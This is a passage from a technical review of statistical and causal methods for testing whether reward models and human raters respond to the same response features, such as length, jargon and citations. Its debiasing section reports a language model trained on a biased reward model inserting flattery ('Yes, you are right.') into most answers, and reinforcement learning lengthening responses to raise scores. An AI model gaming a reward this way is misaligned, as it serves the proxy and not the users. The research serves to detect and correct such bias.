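where Y* is 1 if the user likes the response and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in a casual conversation. The method, ImplicitRM, estimates both probabilities and uses them to infer how many uncopied responses people liked. If users like 40% of responses and would act on half of those, they copy 20%, and they also liked a quarter of the responses they didn't copy.

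Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on three preference datasets with simulated copying. The table shows the share of variance in the true labels that each reward model explained:

| Dataset | Treating uncopied as disliked | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 79% |

They also prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. Copying data alone can't show whether they are, because a copying rate of 20% could mean that users like 40% of responses and copy half of those, or that they like 25% and copy 80% of those. Users might copy a longer response more often because they like it more or because it contains more text worth pasting into a document.

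Morandi and Viswanathan had the same problem with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Without outside information about response rates, their models missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the uncorrected average. Rough knowledge of how often people click thumbs-up, and how much more often they click thumbs-down, reduced their best model's error to between 4 and 13 points. Even a 4-point error is large if the effect of length is only a few points, so a developer would do better to ask a random sample of users for ratings and try to get nearly all of them to reply.

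Even users who vote may not have read everything. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) models the probability of a click on a search result as the probability that the user looks at the result, which depends on its rank, multiplied by the probability that the user then clicks. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) separates the choice of which answer to read from the vote, and notes that earlier votes influence later ones. According to *compar:IA* (2026), some people who use the French government's site for comparing chatbots may not read both responses and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. Length would then have a causal effect on judged quality, even if it didn't help readers.

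Paid raters leave fewer gaps, but developers may discard some of their ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks on which raters disagreed most, and also the 22% in which the average preference rounded to zero. This may be sensible for training a reward model, but it selects tasks by their outcome. Leaving out the ties would increase the second response's lead over the first from 5.1 to 6.5 percentage points, so a test of a feature should include them.

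### Model updates and token limits

A model update resembles a natural experiment because it changes every user's responses on a known date, but it can change several features at once. Suppose that average length rises from 200 to 300 words and the average rating rises by 0.20. The new model is probably also more accurate, so attributing the whole increase to length would repeat the earlier mistake with versions A and B. Tribbia (2026) points out in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* that marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal changes in demand often coincide with a launch. These can distort a comparison of ratings before and after the update, a problem that a randomized test of two versions avoids.

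A developer can check whether the mix of prompts and raters changed on that date, and can also check a placebo outcome, such as the ratings of another model that was not updated. If those ratings rose by 0.15 on the same day, the launch probably changed who was rating or how generous they were, and only about 0.05 of the increase can be attributed to the update. That 0.05 still combines the effect of length with the effects of everything else that changed.

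A token limit seems more specific, because it stops the response at a fixed length without changing the text up to that point. But it also leaves responses unfinished. Suppose that a randomly assigned limit cuts off 20% of answers, removing 300 words from each, and that raters take 2 points off an unfinished answer but don't care about length. The limit lowers average length by 60 words and the average rating by 0.40 points. Dividing the change in rating by the change in length gives an estimated effect of 0.67 points per 100 words, although the true effect of length is zero.

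Counting the answers that stop in the middle of a sentence would reveal this problem. Prompts whose answers always stay far below the limit provide a placebo test. The limit can't affect those answers, so a difference in their ratings would mean that the two groups of users differ in some other way. Finding no difference would support the randomization but wouldn't measure the penalty for unfinished answers. Telling the model to finish within a word limit avoids the penalty, but that instruction may also change the content.

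### Comparing users of the same version

Tribbia proposes a way to learn from updates without withholding them from anyone. A new version may improve coding more than creative writing, so people who mostly write code get a larger improvement than people who mostly write fiction. The method compares users of the same version, which removes any effect of the launch that is the same for everyone.

The first step is to calculate how good the model is at what each user does,

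Q = Σ w_c q_c,

where w_c is the share of the user's activity in task category c and q_c is the version's quality in that category. The analyst then subtracts the average Q of all users of that version and relates the difference to engagement. The shares come from the weeks before the first update. Current shares would cause trouble if people moved towards tasks that the model had become better at. Economists call this a shift-share design.

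Tribbia tested the estimator on synthetic data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three versions. In these data, quality had a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds that a user was active.

| Method | Estimate (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|
| Same-version comparison | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Same, corrected for measurement error | 1.02 |
| Current task shares | 0.62 |
| No adjustment for version | 0.63 |

The main estimates are too low because a few weeks of activity measure a user's habits imperfectly. Dividing by 0.861, the average correlation between a user's earlier and later task shares, corrects for this. The same correction made the estimates for two other outcomes less accurate. It raised the estimate for session length from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true value was 0.400. It also moved the estimate for the risk that a user leaves from −0.82 to −0.95, further from the true value of −0.60.

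It is harder to establish that differences in users' tasks are as good as random. In the synthetic data, quality rises from 3.50 to 4.41 for coding and from 2.79 to 3.77 for creative writing. Suppose one user spends 80% of the time on code and 20% on fiction, and another does the reverse. The first user's Q is higher by 0.43 before the improvements and by 0.38 after them. Since almost all of the difference existed before the improvements, the comparison is mostly between programmers and fiction writers.

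If programmers' jobs make them more active by 0.40 on the log-odds scale, the method would give an estimate of about 0.40/0.43 = 0.93 even if quality had no effect. Tribbia adjusts for earlier engagement and type of subscription, which should remove much of this difference if it is stable. But the adjustment would not remove a difference that grows over time, for instance because employers increasingly expect programmers to use the chatbot. Tribbia acknowledges this risk. Success on synthetic data can't rule it out, because whoever generates the data decides whether such a trend exists.

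The paper's falsification tests do not rule it out either. Shuffling Q among users of the same version correctly made the effect disappear (p = 0.76), but shuffling also removes any confounding between tasks and engagement. A second test used the next version's quality, which can't affect people yet. It found a strong effect because the two versions' quality correlated at 0.97 in the synthetic data, so the test could not tell them apart. The method correctly found no effect on the number of prompts, a placebo outcome that quality did not affect in the simulation. With real data, the analyst would need an outcome that programmers' work habits influence but the model's quality doesn't.

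A developer could adapt the method to response length by using each category's average response length in place of its quality score, and ratings in place of engagement. An update that lengthened coding answers by 200 words and other answers by 20 would affect programmers most. Comparing the change in each user's ratings would remove permanent differences between programmers and fiction writers. The change in ratings over the weeks before the update could serve as a placebo outcome, since it should not depend on how much a user's answers later grew. The developer should also check whether the share of unrated answers changed more for programmers than for others. Even if these checks succeed, the new coding answers may be better as well as longer, in which case exclusion would fail.

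## Comparing the result with regression adjustment and edited responses

A developer can learn what people think of longer coding answers by lengthening an answer and asking people which version they prefer, without waiting for a model update. The main objection to borrowing methods from Mendelian randomization is that text is much easier to change than the level of a fat in the blood. A developer can also skip the experiment and collect ordinary ratings, measure as many features as possible and hold them constant in a regression.

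### Ratings of edited responses

Editing lets the researcher give every edited response the feature, including in combinations that a language model rarely produces, such as a long answer with few facts. The analysis is also simple, because if length doesn't matter, people should choose the longer version half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected such choices on pairs created by double rewriting. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. The reward models scored these versions higher in 60.1% and 47.5% of pairs, respectively. The human figures exclude ties and split votes, which leaves about 90 pairs per feature, so the 95% interval for length runs from roughly 24% to 44%, still well below the reward models' 60.1%.

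These percentages measure the effect of length only if the edit changed nothing else. The prompt included that instruction, but the paper's example of a length edit shows how hard it is to follow. A 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. The new version adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day, hedges a plain statement with "may", and calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". Someone who rejects it may be objecting to the jargon or the clumsy style rather than the length.

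General requests to improve a text change even more. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a language model edited advice that people had posted on Reddit, and the average length rose from 113 to 317 words. Raters liked these versions best overall. Edits guided by experts left the length at about 120 words and ranked last. Length may explain this ranking, but the two kinds of edit also differed in who decided what to change. When raters considered long-term benefit instead, they favored edited advice that GPT-4o had originally written.

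*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also reports that results depended on what raters were asked. Raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some raters clearly favored the human originals and others the modified versions.

The earlier legal experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how large a length edit can become. They regenerated the intermediate document to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as the original had been shorter. Excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, so a 500-word intermediate document paired with a 1,000-word excellent one had to grow to about 1,500 words. A model can hardly triple the length of a legal analysis without adding substance.

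When twelve lawyers judged the new pairs, the excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage comes from a simple model,

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L,

where L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. The model assumes that Q stayed the same, so L is too high if the added substance improved the weaker documents. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for Q from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

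Edited text may also be unlike anything the model writes. If the model seldom pads its answers, a developer learns little about current users' experience from finding that people dislike padding. The finding can still matter for training, since a reward model that gives padded answers higher scores may lead a language model trained with it to produce them.

### Small effects need many ratings

If people choose the version with the feature in a share 50% + d of comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting the preference requires about

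n = (1.4/d)²

independent ratings. That is about 800 ratings for a preference of 55% and 20,000 for one of 51%. Testing 20 features in separate experiments multiplies the number by 20. A researcher can save ratings by changing several features independently in the same response, so that each rating provides information about all of them, but heavily edited text is more likely to read strangely.

Juzek and Ward (2025) ran into this problem in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, where they tested whether people prefer the words that language models overuse. They first compared scientific text from a Llama model before and after it was trained on human preferences. For example, the later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. They scored each word based on the increase in its use.

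Juzek and Ward considered comparing random pairs of abstracts but concluded that this would take an extraordinarily large number of ratings. Instead, they generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and picked 30 pairs that were similar in length but had very different word scores. Because they selected the texts instead of editing them, every text is real model output. The versions in a pair may also differ in other ways, and Juzek and Ward say they can't entirely rule out differences in syntax or style.

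They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where many of the people who rate responses for AI companies live. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. People chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test rejects an even split (p < 0.01), but it treats the ratings as independent even though they come from about 200 people and only 30 pairs.

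A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its result is highly significant because it tests the 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%. This interval includes 50%, so the evidence for a preference is weaker than the paper suggests.

Choosing extreme pairs to reduce the number of ratings needed can also change the effect. The pairs with the largest differences in word score were those in which one version contained the word "nuanced". People chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out. If so, readers may like a few of these words but find many of them annoying, and we would learn little about ordinary responses from an experiment on extreme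 pairs.

### Holding measured features constant

Regression can estimate the effects of many features from one set of ordinary ratings. It assumes that the measured features include all the confounders. If one is missing, the estimated effect of length is wrong by

(effect of the missing feature on the rating) × (its increase per unit of length, among responses that are alike on the measured features).

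For example, if every extra 100 words come with 0.3 more worked examples, and each example raises the rating by 0.5, leaving the number of examples out of the regression adds 0.15 to the estimated effect of 100 words. Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce this error.

The most thorough recent attempt covers accuracy as well as style. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous responses from two randomly assigned models. Their model gives each response a value V that depends on 13 features such as length and formatting, on which of 105 language models wrote it, and on its factual accuracy, which another language model scored from 0 to 10. If the user doesn't reject both responses, the chance that A beats B is σ(V_A − V_B), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The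 weights also vary between users and types of prompt. For a user with average tastes and an average prompt, the estimates are:

| Difference between two otherwise similar responses | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |

Averages hide disagreement, since an estimated 42% of users prefer the response without a table.

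If these were causal effects, one standard deviation of extra length would more than make up for a drop in accuracy from 10 to 7. There are reasons to doubt that they are causal. A second language model put only about 81% of responses in the same band of low, medium or high accuracy, and errors in the accuracy score can lead the regression to attribute some of accuracy's effect to length. The score also measures correctness but not completeness, so a longer answer may win because it is more complete. Controlling for which model wrote each response removes differences in average quality, but not a model's particular strength on some prompts. Fradkin and colleagues also have to assume that users' tastes are unrelated to their prompts and to the features of the responses, and that voluntary voting doesn't distort the distribution of tastes.

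Whether the estimates are causal matters when someone uses them to change responses. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with known tastes and told a language model what those tastes were. They predict that the resulting responses would beat the model's usual ones 68% of the time. Links account for 42% of the gain over a fresh response written without such instructions. If users who seem to like links actually like the well-researched answers that tend to contain them, adding links to ordinary answers would achieve less. The study collected no new human votes to test the prediction.

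A regression also needs enough responses in which the features don't go together. In the original legal comparisons, the better document was the longer one 99.3% of the time, so a regression could hardly separate the effect of quality from that of length. Yang and colleagues also checked whether lawyers preferred the better document more often when the difference in length was larger. They found no clear trend: the shares were 64%, 67%, 71% and 66% from the smallest to the largest quarter of differences. Many choices changed when the documents were regenerated, but an analyst who had only these shares might have concluded that length was unimportant. Yang and colleagues note that lawyers may respond to which document is longer and not to how much longer it is. If so, a regression that assumes each extra word has the same effect has the wrong form.

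### Citations in scientific answers

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) applied regression to choices between scientific answers in two datasets, SciArena and ResearchQA. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning rises when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena (12,249 comparisons) | ResearchQA (169 comparisons) |
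|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

The study concludes that people prefer more diverse citations but fewer of them overall. The second part is easy to misread, because the regression holds diversity constant. Diversity here is the Shannon entropy of the sources,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is source i's share of the citations. Four sources cited once each have a diversity of 2. Citing each of them twice doubles the number of citations but leaves the diversity at 2, while citing eight different sources once each raises it to 3. The negative estimate therefore describes something closer to repeated citation of the same sources. It doesn't show that removing sources would please readers.

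The estimates for length differ greatly between the datasets. Hou and colleagues suggest this is because the annotators, data collection and responses differ. The regressions may also contribute, because only the one for SciArena controls for which model wrote each answer. SciArena covers 23 language models, whereas every ResearchQA pair compares the same two. If one of those two wrote longer answers and people preferred them for other reasons, the ResearchQA estimate for length would be too high.

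Hou and colleagues state that their results are correlations and do not show that these features cause preferences. They edited the reference lists in ResearchQA, for instance by inserting wrong publication years or shuffling the words in titles, but showed the edited versions only to language models. Those two kinds of edit lowered the models' preference for the edited answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Showing the same versions to researchers would directly test whether people care about accurate references.

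### When regression predicts the experiment

Regression can predict the results of edits well under favorable conditions. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between two numbers or two baby names. They fitted a regression to choices between randomly paired items, then constructed minimal pairs that differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others. The regression's predictions correlated with the results on the minimal pairs at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

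The judges were language models choosing between very simple items, not people rating responses. A researcher can list most of what might matter about a three-digit number, but not about a 300-word answer. The random pairing also removed the confounding by prompts and users that affects ordinary votes. Even so, the predictions were off by an average of 5.1 percentage points for numbers and 7.8 for names, which is more than twice the preference for overused words. A high correlation shows the regression ranks the effects well, but its estimate of a small effect can still have the wrong sign.

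Raw comparisons of numbers can also mislead. Multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of ordinary comparisons, depending on the model, but 81% to 85% of minimal pairs. One possible reason for the gap is that multiples of 10 tend to have lower digit sums, and several of the models preferred higher ones. Even the edit can't isolate the feature completely, because the other number in the pair can't be divisible by both 2 and 5.

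### How to read a disagreement

| Approach | Main assumption | Typical bias | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling or randomly assigned instructions | Chance decides which response people see; crediting the feature alone also requires exclusion | The feature gets credit for whatever comes with it | Bundled effect, or the isolated effect if several instruments can separate the features |
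| Edited responses | The edit changes only the feature | Side effects of the edit and unnatural text | Isolated effect, for the chosen texts and style of editing |
| Regression on measured features | The measured features include all confounders | Missing or badly measured features | Effect with the measured features held fixed and the unmeasured ones still bundled |

Ordinary and edited responses give opposite results for jargon. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, people chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. One likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise, while adding it to a finished answer makes the answer harder to read without adding expertise. But the 54.4% figure isn't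 adjusted for other differences between the responses, and the two sets of pairs came from different prompts. To establish that jargon alone has a different effect from jargon combined with the traits that usually accompany it, a researcher would need to compare randomly sampled and edited responses to the same prompts, using the same raters.

In a constructed example, randomly sampled long answers get ratings 0.30 higher than short ones, but lengthening a short answer by editing lowers its rating by 0.10. The sampled long answers contain two more facts on average, and a separate experiment finds that each fact adds 0.20 at a fixed length. The two results then fit together:

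−0.10 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.30.

Neither is wrong, because 0.30 is the bundled effect and −0.10 the isolated one.

If the sampled long answers contained only one more fact, the same sum would give 0.10 and leave 0.20 unexplained. The gap may exist because the edit made the text worse. To check, the researcher can rewrite some answers without changing their length and have people rate them alongside the originals. If rewriting alone lowers ratings by 0.20, the corrected effect of length is +0.10, and adding 0.20 for the extra fact again gives 0.30. If rewriting doesn't lower ratings, the sampled answers probably differ in some feature that nobody has measured.

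The methods can also agree on a wrong estimate. A language model that edits an answer to be longer may add facts too. Sampling, editing, and a regression that leaves out the number of facts could then all estimate an effect of 0.30, even though length alone has no effect. Counting the facts in the edited pairs would reveal the problem, and having a person or a different model make the edits would reduce the risk.

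## Judging whether the reward model and people respond to the same feature

A developer can use estimates of how people respond to length to test a reward model by having the model score the same responses that people judged. For each pair, the developer then knows which response a person chose and the difference between the model's scores for the longer and shorter responses.

### Scoring the pairs that people judged

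In a hypothetical example, a developer samples two responses to each of several thousand prompts and keeps the pairs that differ in length. People see the two responses in random order and choose one. The reward model scores both, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in score into the probability that one response beats the other.

| Pairs | Longer response's average chance of winning, from the model's scores | Share of pairs in which people choose the longer response |
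|---|---|---|
| All discordant pairs | 68% | 56% |
| 900 pairs with equal numbers of facts | 63% | 50% |

Longer responses tend to contain more facts, so the preferences in the first row could be for facts rather than length. When both responses contain the same number of facts, people no longer favor the longer one, but the reward model still scores it higher.

The 50% figure for people has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/900), or 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 47% to 53%. To test the gap between people and the model, the developer codes each human choice as 1 if the person chose the longer response and 0 if not, then subtracts the model's probability for that pair. These differences average −0.13. If their standard deviation is 0.54, the standard error is 0.018 and the 95% interval for the gap is about 9 to 17 points, too far from zero for chance to explain.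 If each person judges many pairs, the judgments are not independent, and the standard error has to allow for that.

The gap shows that the reward model favors longer responses more than people do, but the developer still needs to edit the text or the activations to establish that length itself raises the reward.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the closest published study to a joint test, in which reward models and people judged the same edited pairs. Their main measure is how often a model's choice conflicts with the majority of three human judges, which averaged 39.4%. This rate mixes bias towards a feature with ordinary disagreement. If a model and a group of people independently choose the longer response in 60% of pairs each, they conflict in 48% of pairs, although neither favors length more than the other. This may have happened with flattery, where the reward models chose the flattering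 version about as often as people did but still conflicted with them substantially. The difference between how often models and people choose the version with the feature, shown in the table, is a better measure of bias.

### Calibrating the model's probabilities

The model's 63% depends on the scale of its scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but a lead that meant a 63% chance of winning now means 74%. A model can therefore rank responses well and still be too confident. A simple correction multiplies the difference in score by a constant a,

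P(A beats B) = σ(a[r(A) − r(B)]),

and chooses a so that the probabilities fit people's choices in a separate set of pairs. Pairs of equal length are suitable because a bias towards length can't affect them. If a is 0.6 and the lead is the same in every pair, the 63% becomes 58% and the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. Counting how often the model scores the longer response higher avoids the problem of scale, but it treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 3.

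The calibration should not include length. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrate an AI judge's scores, with an option to also adjust for response length. That adjustment helps predict quality, but here it would remove the bias the developer is looking for.

### How small an effect is negligible

A human share of 50% doesn't prove that length has no effect. The interval includes effects of up to 3 points in either direction, and a smaller sample would have made an insignificant result even more likely. The developer should therefore state in advance how small an effect counts as negligible, perhaps by comparing it with the effect of a feature that clearly matters. If one extra fact raises a response's share of wins from 50% to 60%, the developer might decide to ignore any effect less than half that size, which sets the margin at 5 points.

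The usual test at the 5% level checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here that interval runs from 47.3% to 52.7%, well within 45% to 55%, so the effect is negligible by this standard. With a margin of 2 points, the same data would be inconclusive. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about

n = (1.46/margin)²

pairs, which is about 850 for a margin of 5 points and 5,300 for a margin of 2.

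Testing many features calls for stricter thresholds. With 20 features, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 20, so each test must pass at 0.25%. The gap of 13 points is about seven standard errors and passes easily. The interval for the negligible-effect test widens to between 45.3% and 54.7%, which only just fits inside the 5-point margin. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is reasonable for a first screen if the developer will test the accepted features again on new data. It sorts the 20 p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 5% × k/20, and accepts the features with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted features.

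### Four verdicts

With a margin for the score and another for people's choices, each feature that affects at least one of them gets one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Effect on the score | Effect on people's choices | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on and causal | Beyond the margin | Beyond the margin | Compare the direction and size of the two effects |
| Relied on and not causal | Beyond the margin | Within the margin | Reduce the model's reliance |
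| Causal but ignored | Within the margin | Beyond the margin | Add training pairs that differ in the feature |
| Undecided | Interval crosses the margin | Or this interval does | Collect more data and leave the model alone for now |

In the example, if edits confirm that the reward model relies on length and the margin is 5 points, the verdict is that length is relied on but does not cause human-judged quality. If the margin is 2 points, the verdict is undecided. Either verdict concerns only the effect of length by itself, so asking the language model for longer answers may still please users.

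The reward model can still be wrong under the first verdict. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, length affected people's choices in the opposite direction from the models' scores. Correcting a model is more urgent when it rewards something people dislike than when it rewards something they ignore.

### Reward as the exposure

Testing one feature at a time misses any feature that nobody thought to measure. A broader test treats the score itself as the exposure and checks whether changes that raise the score also raise ratings, whatever features they act through. It measures each randomly assigned instruction's effect on both the average score and the average rating.

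A score can correlate strongly with ratings and still fail this test. In another constructed example, the number of facts F and the length L each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. The reward model's score is F + L, while people's rating is F − 0.3L, so people mildly dislike length. Across ordinary responses, score and rating correlate at 0.68, and each point of score predicts 0.35 more rating points. Three instructions have these effects:

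| Instruction | Facts | Length | Score | Rating predicted from the score | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add facts | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.70 | +0.25 | +0.44 |
| Give examples | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.60 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Be wordier | 0 | +0.6 | +0.60 | +0.21 | −0.18 |

The instructions "Give examples" and "Be wordier" raise the reward model's score equally, but "Give examples" raises human ratings while "Be wordier" lowers them. This difference doesn't show in ordinary responses, because longer ones usually also contain more facts.

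Raters never see the score, so it can't cause their ratings. Landesberg and Narayan treat a judge's score as a surrogate measurement, meaning that the score and the rating both measure the same response. Dividing the change in rating by the change in score therefore gives the number of rating points that come with each point a particular instruction adds to the score, not a causal effect of the score. In Mendelian randomization, different ratios for different instruments can be a sign of pleiotropy, whereas here different ratios show that the model weighs some features differently from people.

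### Surrogate outcomes and proxy metrics

Medical researchers have long had this problem with surrogate outcomes, which are quick measurements used in place of slow ones, such as counts of CD4 white blood cells in place of deaths from AIDS. A treatment can harm patients even though it improves the surrogate and the surrogate correlates with better health. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and "Be wordier" is an example of it.

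*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) applies the theory to language models that stand in for people in experiments. Its central condition, the Prentice criterion, requires that the treatment carry no further information about the outcome once the surrogate and the background variables are known. For a reward model, this means responses with the same score should get the same average rating whether or not the language model had the instruction. To test this, a developer fits a curve that predicts ratings from scores, applies it to new responses, and checks separately for each instruction whether the average prediction error is zero. Pooling the groups could hide a failure, because ratings above the predictions in one group can cancel ratings below them in another.

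They tried this on past experiments that had randomly assigned readers to different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these, one headline was a question and the other was not. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points, but the predictions of a small GPT model implied a drop of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the true effect. Persson and colleagues report that flexible calibration closes the gap, but their best estimate after calibration is 0.079 points, or 68% of the effect. The remaining gap is not significant, partly because calibration nearly doubled the standard error of the estimate. The 95% interval for the gap runs from an overshoot of about 0.02 points to a shortfall of about 0.10, so the calibrated predictions may still miss most of the effect. Concluding that the gap is closed because it is not significant is the same mistake as treating an insignificant human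 preference as proof that people have no preference.

Landesberg and Narayan tested five versions of a chatbot system on 4,961 prompts. They calibrated the judge's scores on one version and checked the average error on the others. The calibration held for three but failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, whose predicted quality was too high by 0.31 on average. The "true" ratings came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the check can catch a bad version, but it doesn't measure how well the scores predict human ratings.

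Companies that have run many experiments can also ask how well effects on a cheap metric track effects on the outcome they care about. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome, across experiments. It equals

correlation of the two true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the true effects on the proxy).

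If the true effects correlate at 0.8 and noise is as large as the variation in the true effects on the proxy, proxy quality is only 0.57. A developer can make the noise in a reward model's average score very small by generating and scoring thousands of extra responses. These should be different responses from the ones people rate, so that chance differences in quality don't affect both averages. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to remove such shared noise from 307 tests of a recommendation system.

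Their approach assumes that new experiments resemble past ones. Reinforcement learning makes that assumption less safe because it favors any change that raises the score. If most past changes improved accuracy, the score may predict human ratings very well until training starts to raise it by making responses longer. In a simulation by Persson and colleagues, a calibration that worked fairly well for two earlier treatments underestimated the effect of a new one, which was 0.72, by 0.14. They conclude that experimenters can't, in general, verify the effects of new interventions without human outcomes. A developer should therefore collect some human ratings for each new version of the language model.

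### How training methods decide what is spurious

The developer learns from the verdict which features the reward model should stop relying on. Several training methods try to remove this reliance, and each needs a way to identify which features are spurious.

With counterfactual invariance, the developer specifies the feature. Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length, for example, and add a penalty to the training loss when the distribution of rewards differs between bins. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to chosen responses. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model then used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and applying it separately to chosen and rejected responses reduced it to 19.78%.

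Making rewards independent of length does more than remove the effect of length itself. If long answers contain more facts, a model that rewards only facts will still score long answers higher on average. The penalty will discourage this, so it can remove the reward for something people value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

The method in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) has a similar difficulty when the developer names the feature, because it keeps only the hidden factors that are independent of that feature. The theory also covers the case where nobody names the feature. The method then looks for factors that all raters respond to and treats factors that only some respond to as spurious. Ng and colleagues point out that a spurious factor shared by all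 raters would look the same as a causal one. Treating it as causal is correct if the target is judged quality, but not necessarily if the target is true quality. The experiments cover only the case where the developer names the feature. When Ng and colleagues varied how often flattery appeared with correct answers, the method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for the method of Wang and colleagues.

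*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* infers the division from preference labels alone. It splits the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is trained to prevent this. Adding a stock phrase to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses lowered average accuracy on altered test pairs by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model. This result is encouraging but hard to explain from the method's objective. The phrase predicted the labels, and the part that determines the reward is supposed to contain whatever predicts them. Length could enter that part for the same reason.

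Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, has a language model list the causal attributes of a good answer, such as factuality and relevance, without naming the spurious ones. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, so that the reward model learns to ignore differences in style when neither answer is relevant. With one base model, average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. The method also did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of edits that preserve meaning. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that causal attributes do not influence spurious ones, which is doubtful for length because adding facts makes an answer longer. If the language model's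 list is wrong, the reward model learns the wrong attributes, but joint tests on human ratings could check the list.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of attributes and edits only the final layer of an existing reward model. For each new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then corrects the highest-ranked ones. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, by 18.0 on a set of human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and by 6.9 on a third benchmark of biases. But the ranking measures only how much the model relies on an attribute, and people may value the attribute it relies on most. Liu and colleagues limit the harm from correcting such an attribute by restricting how much accuracy an edit may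 lose on other preference data. Pairs in which style and quality conflict can't reveal an overcorrection, because a model that penalized style would do well on them.

Other researchers add edited examples to the training data, and their labels also depend on an assumption about whether the feature improves a response. Bharadwaj et al. add pairs in which the version with more of the feature is the rejected one. This cut the average difference between the models' and people's preference for the features from 20.5 to 10.0 points. But it also teaches the model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it, which would be a mistake for list formatting if people like lists. In that study, the reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and conflicted with people in only about 15%. He et al. leave the chosen response alone and add the suspected flaw to the rejected one.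 The label stays correct if people are indifferent to the addition, but it may become wrong if the addition improves the response, as a precise statement of uncertainty might.

### A reporting checklist

A report of a joint test should include:

1. The exact versions of the reward model and the language model, the prompts, and the sampling settings.
2. The definition of the feature, how the researchers measured it, and how well the measure agrees with human coders.
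3. The effect they estimated (bundled or isolated) and the kinds of responses it applies to.
4. The source of random variation, with checks that prompts, raters and display order are balanced.
5. Other features that changed along with the one under test, including those that nobody could hold fixed.
6. The edits that established reliance, their side effects, and the change in score per unit of the feature.
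7. The numbers of prompts, raters and ratings, the share of missing ratings, and the treatment of ties.
8. The calibration constant and the pairs used to estimate it.
9. The margins for a negligible effect, with the date on which the researchers fixed them.
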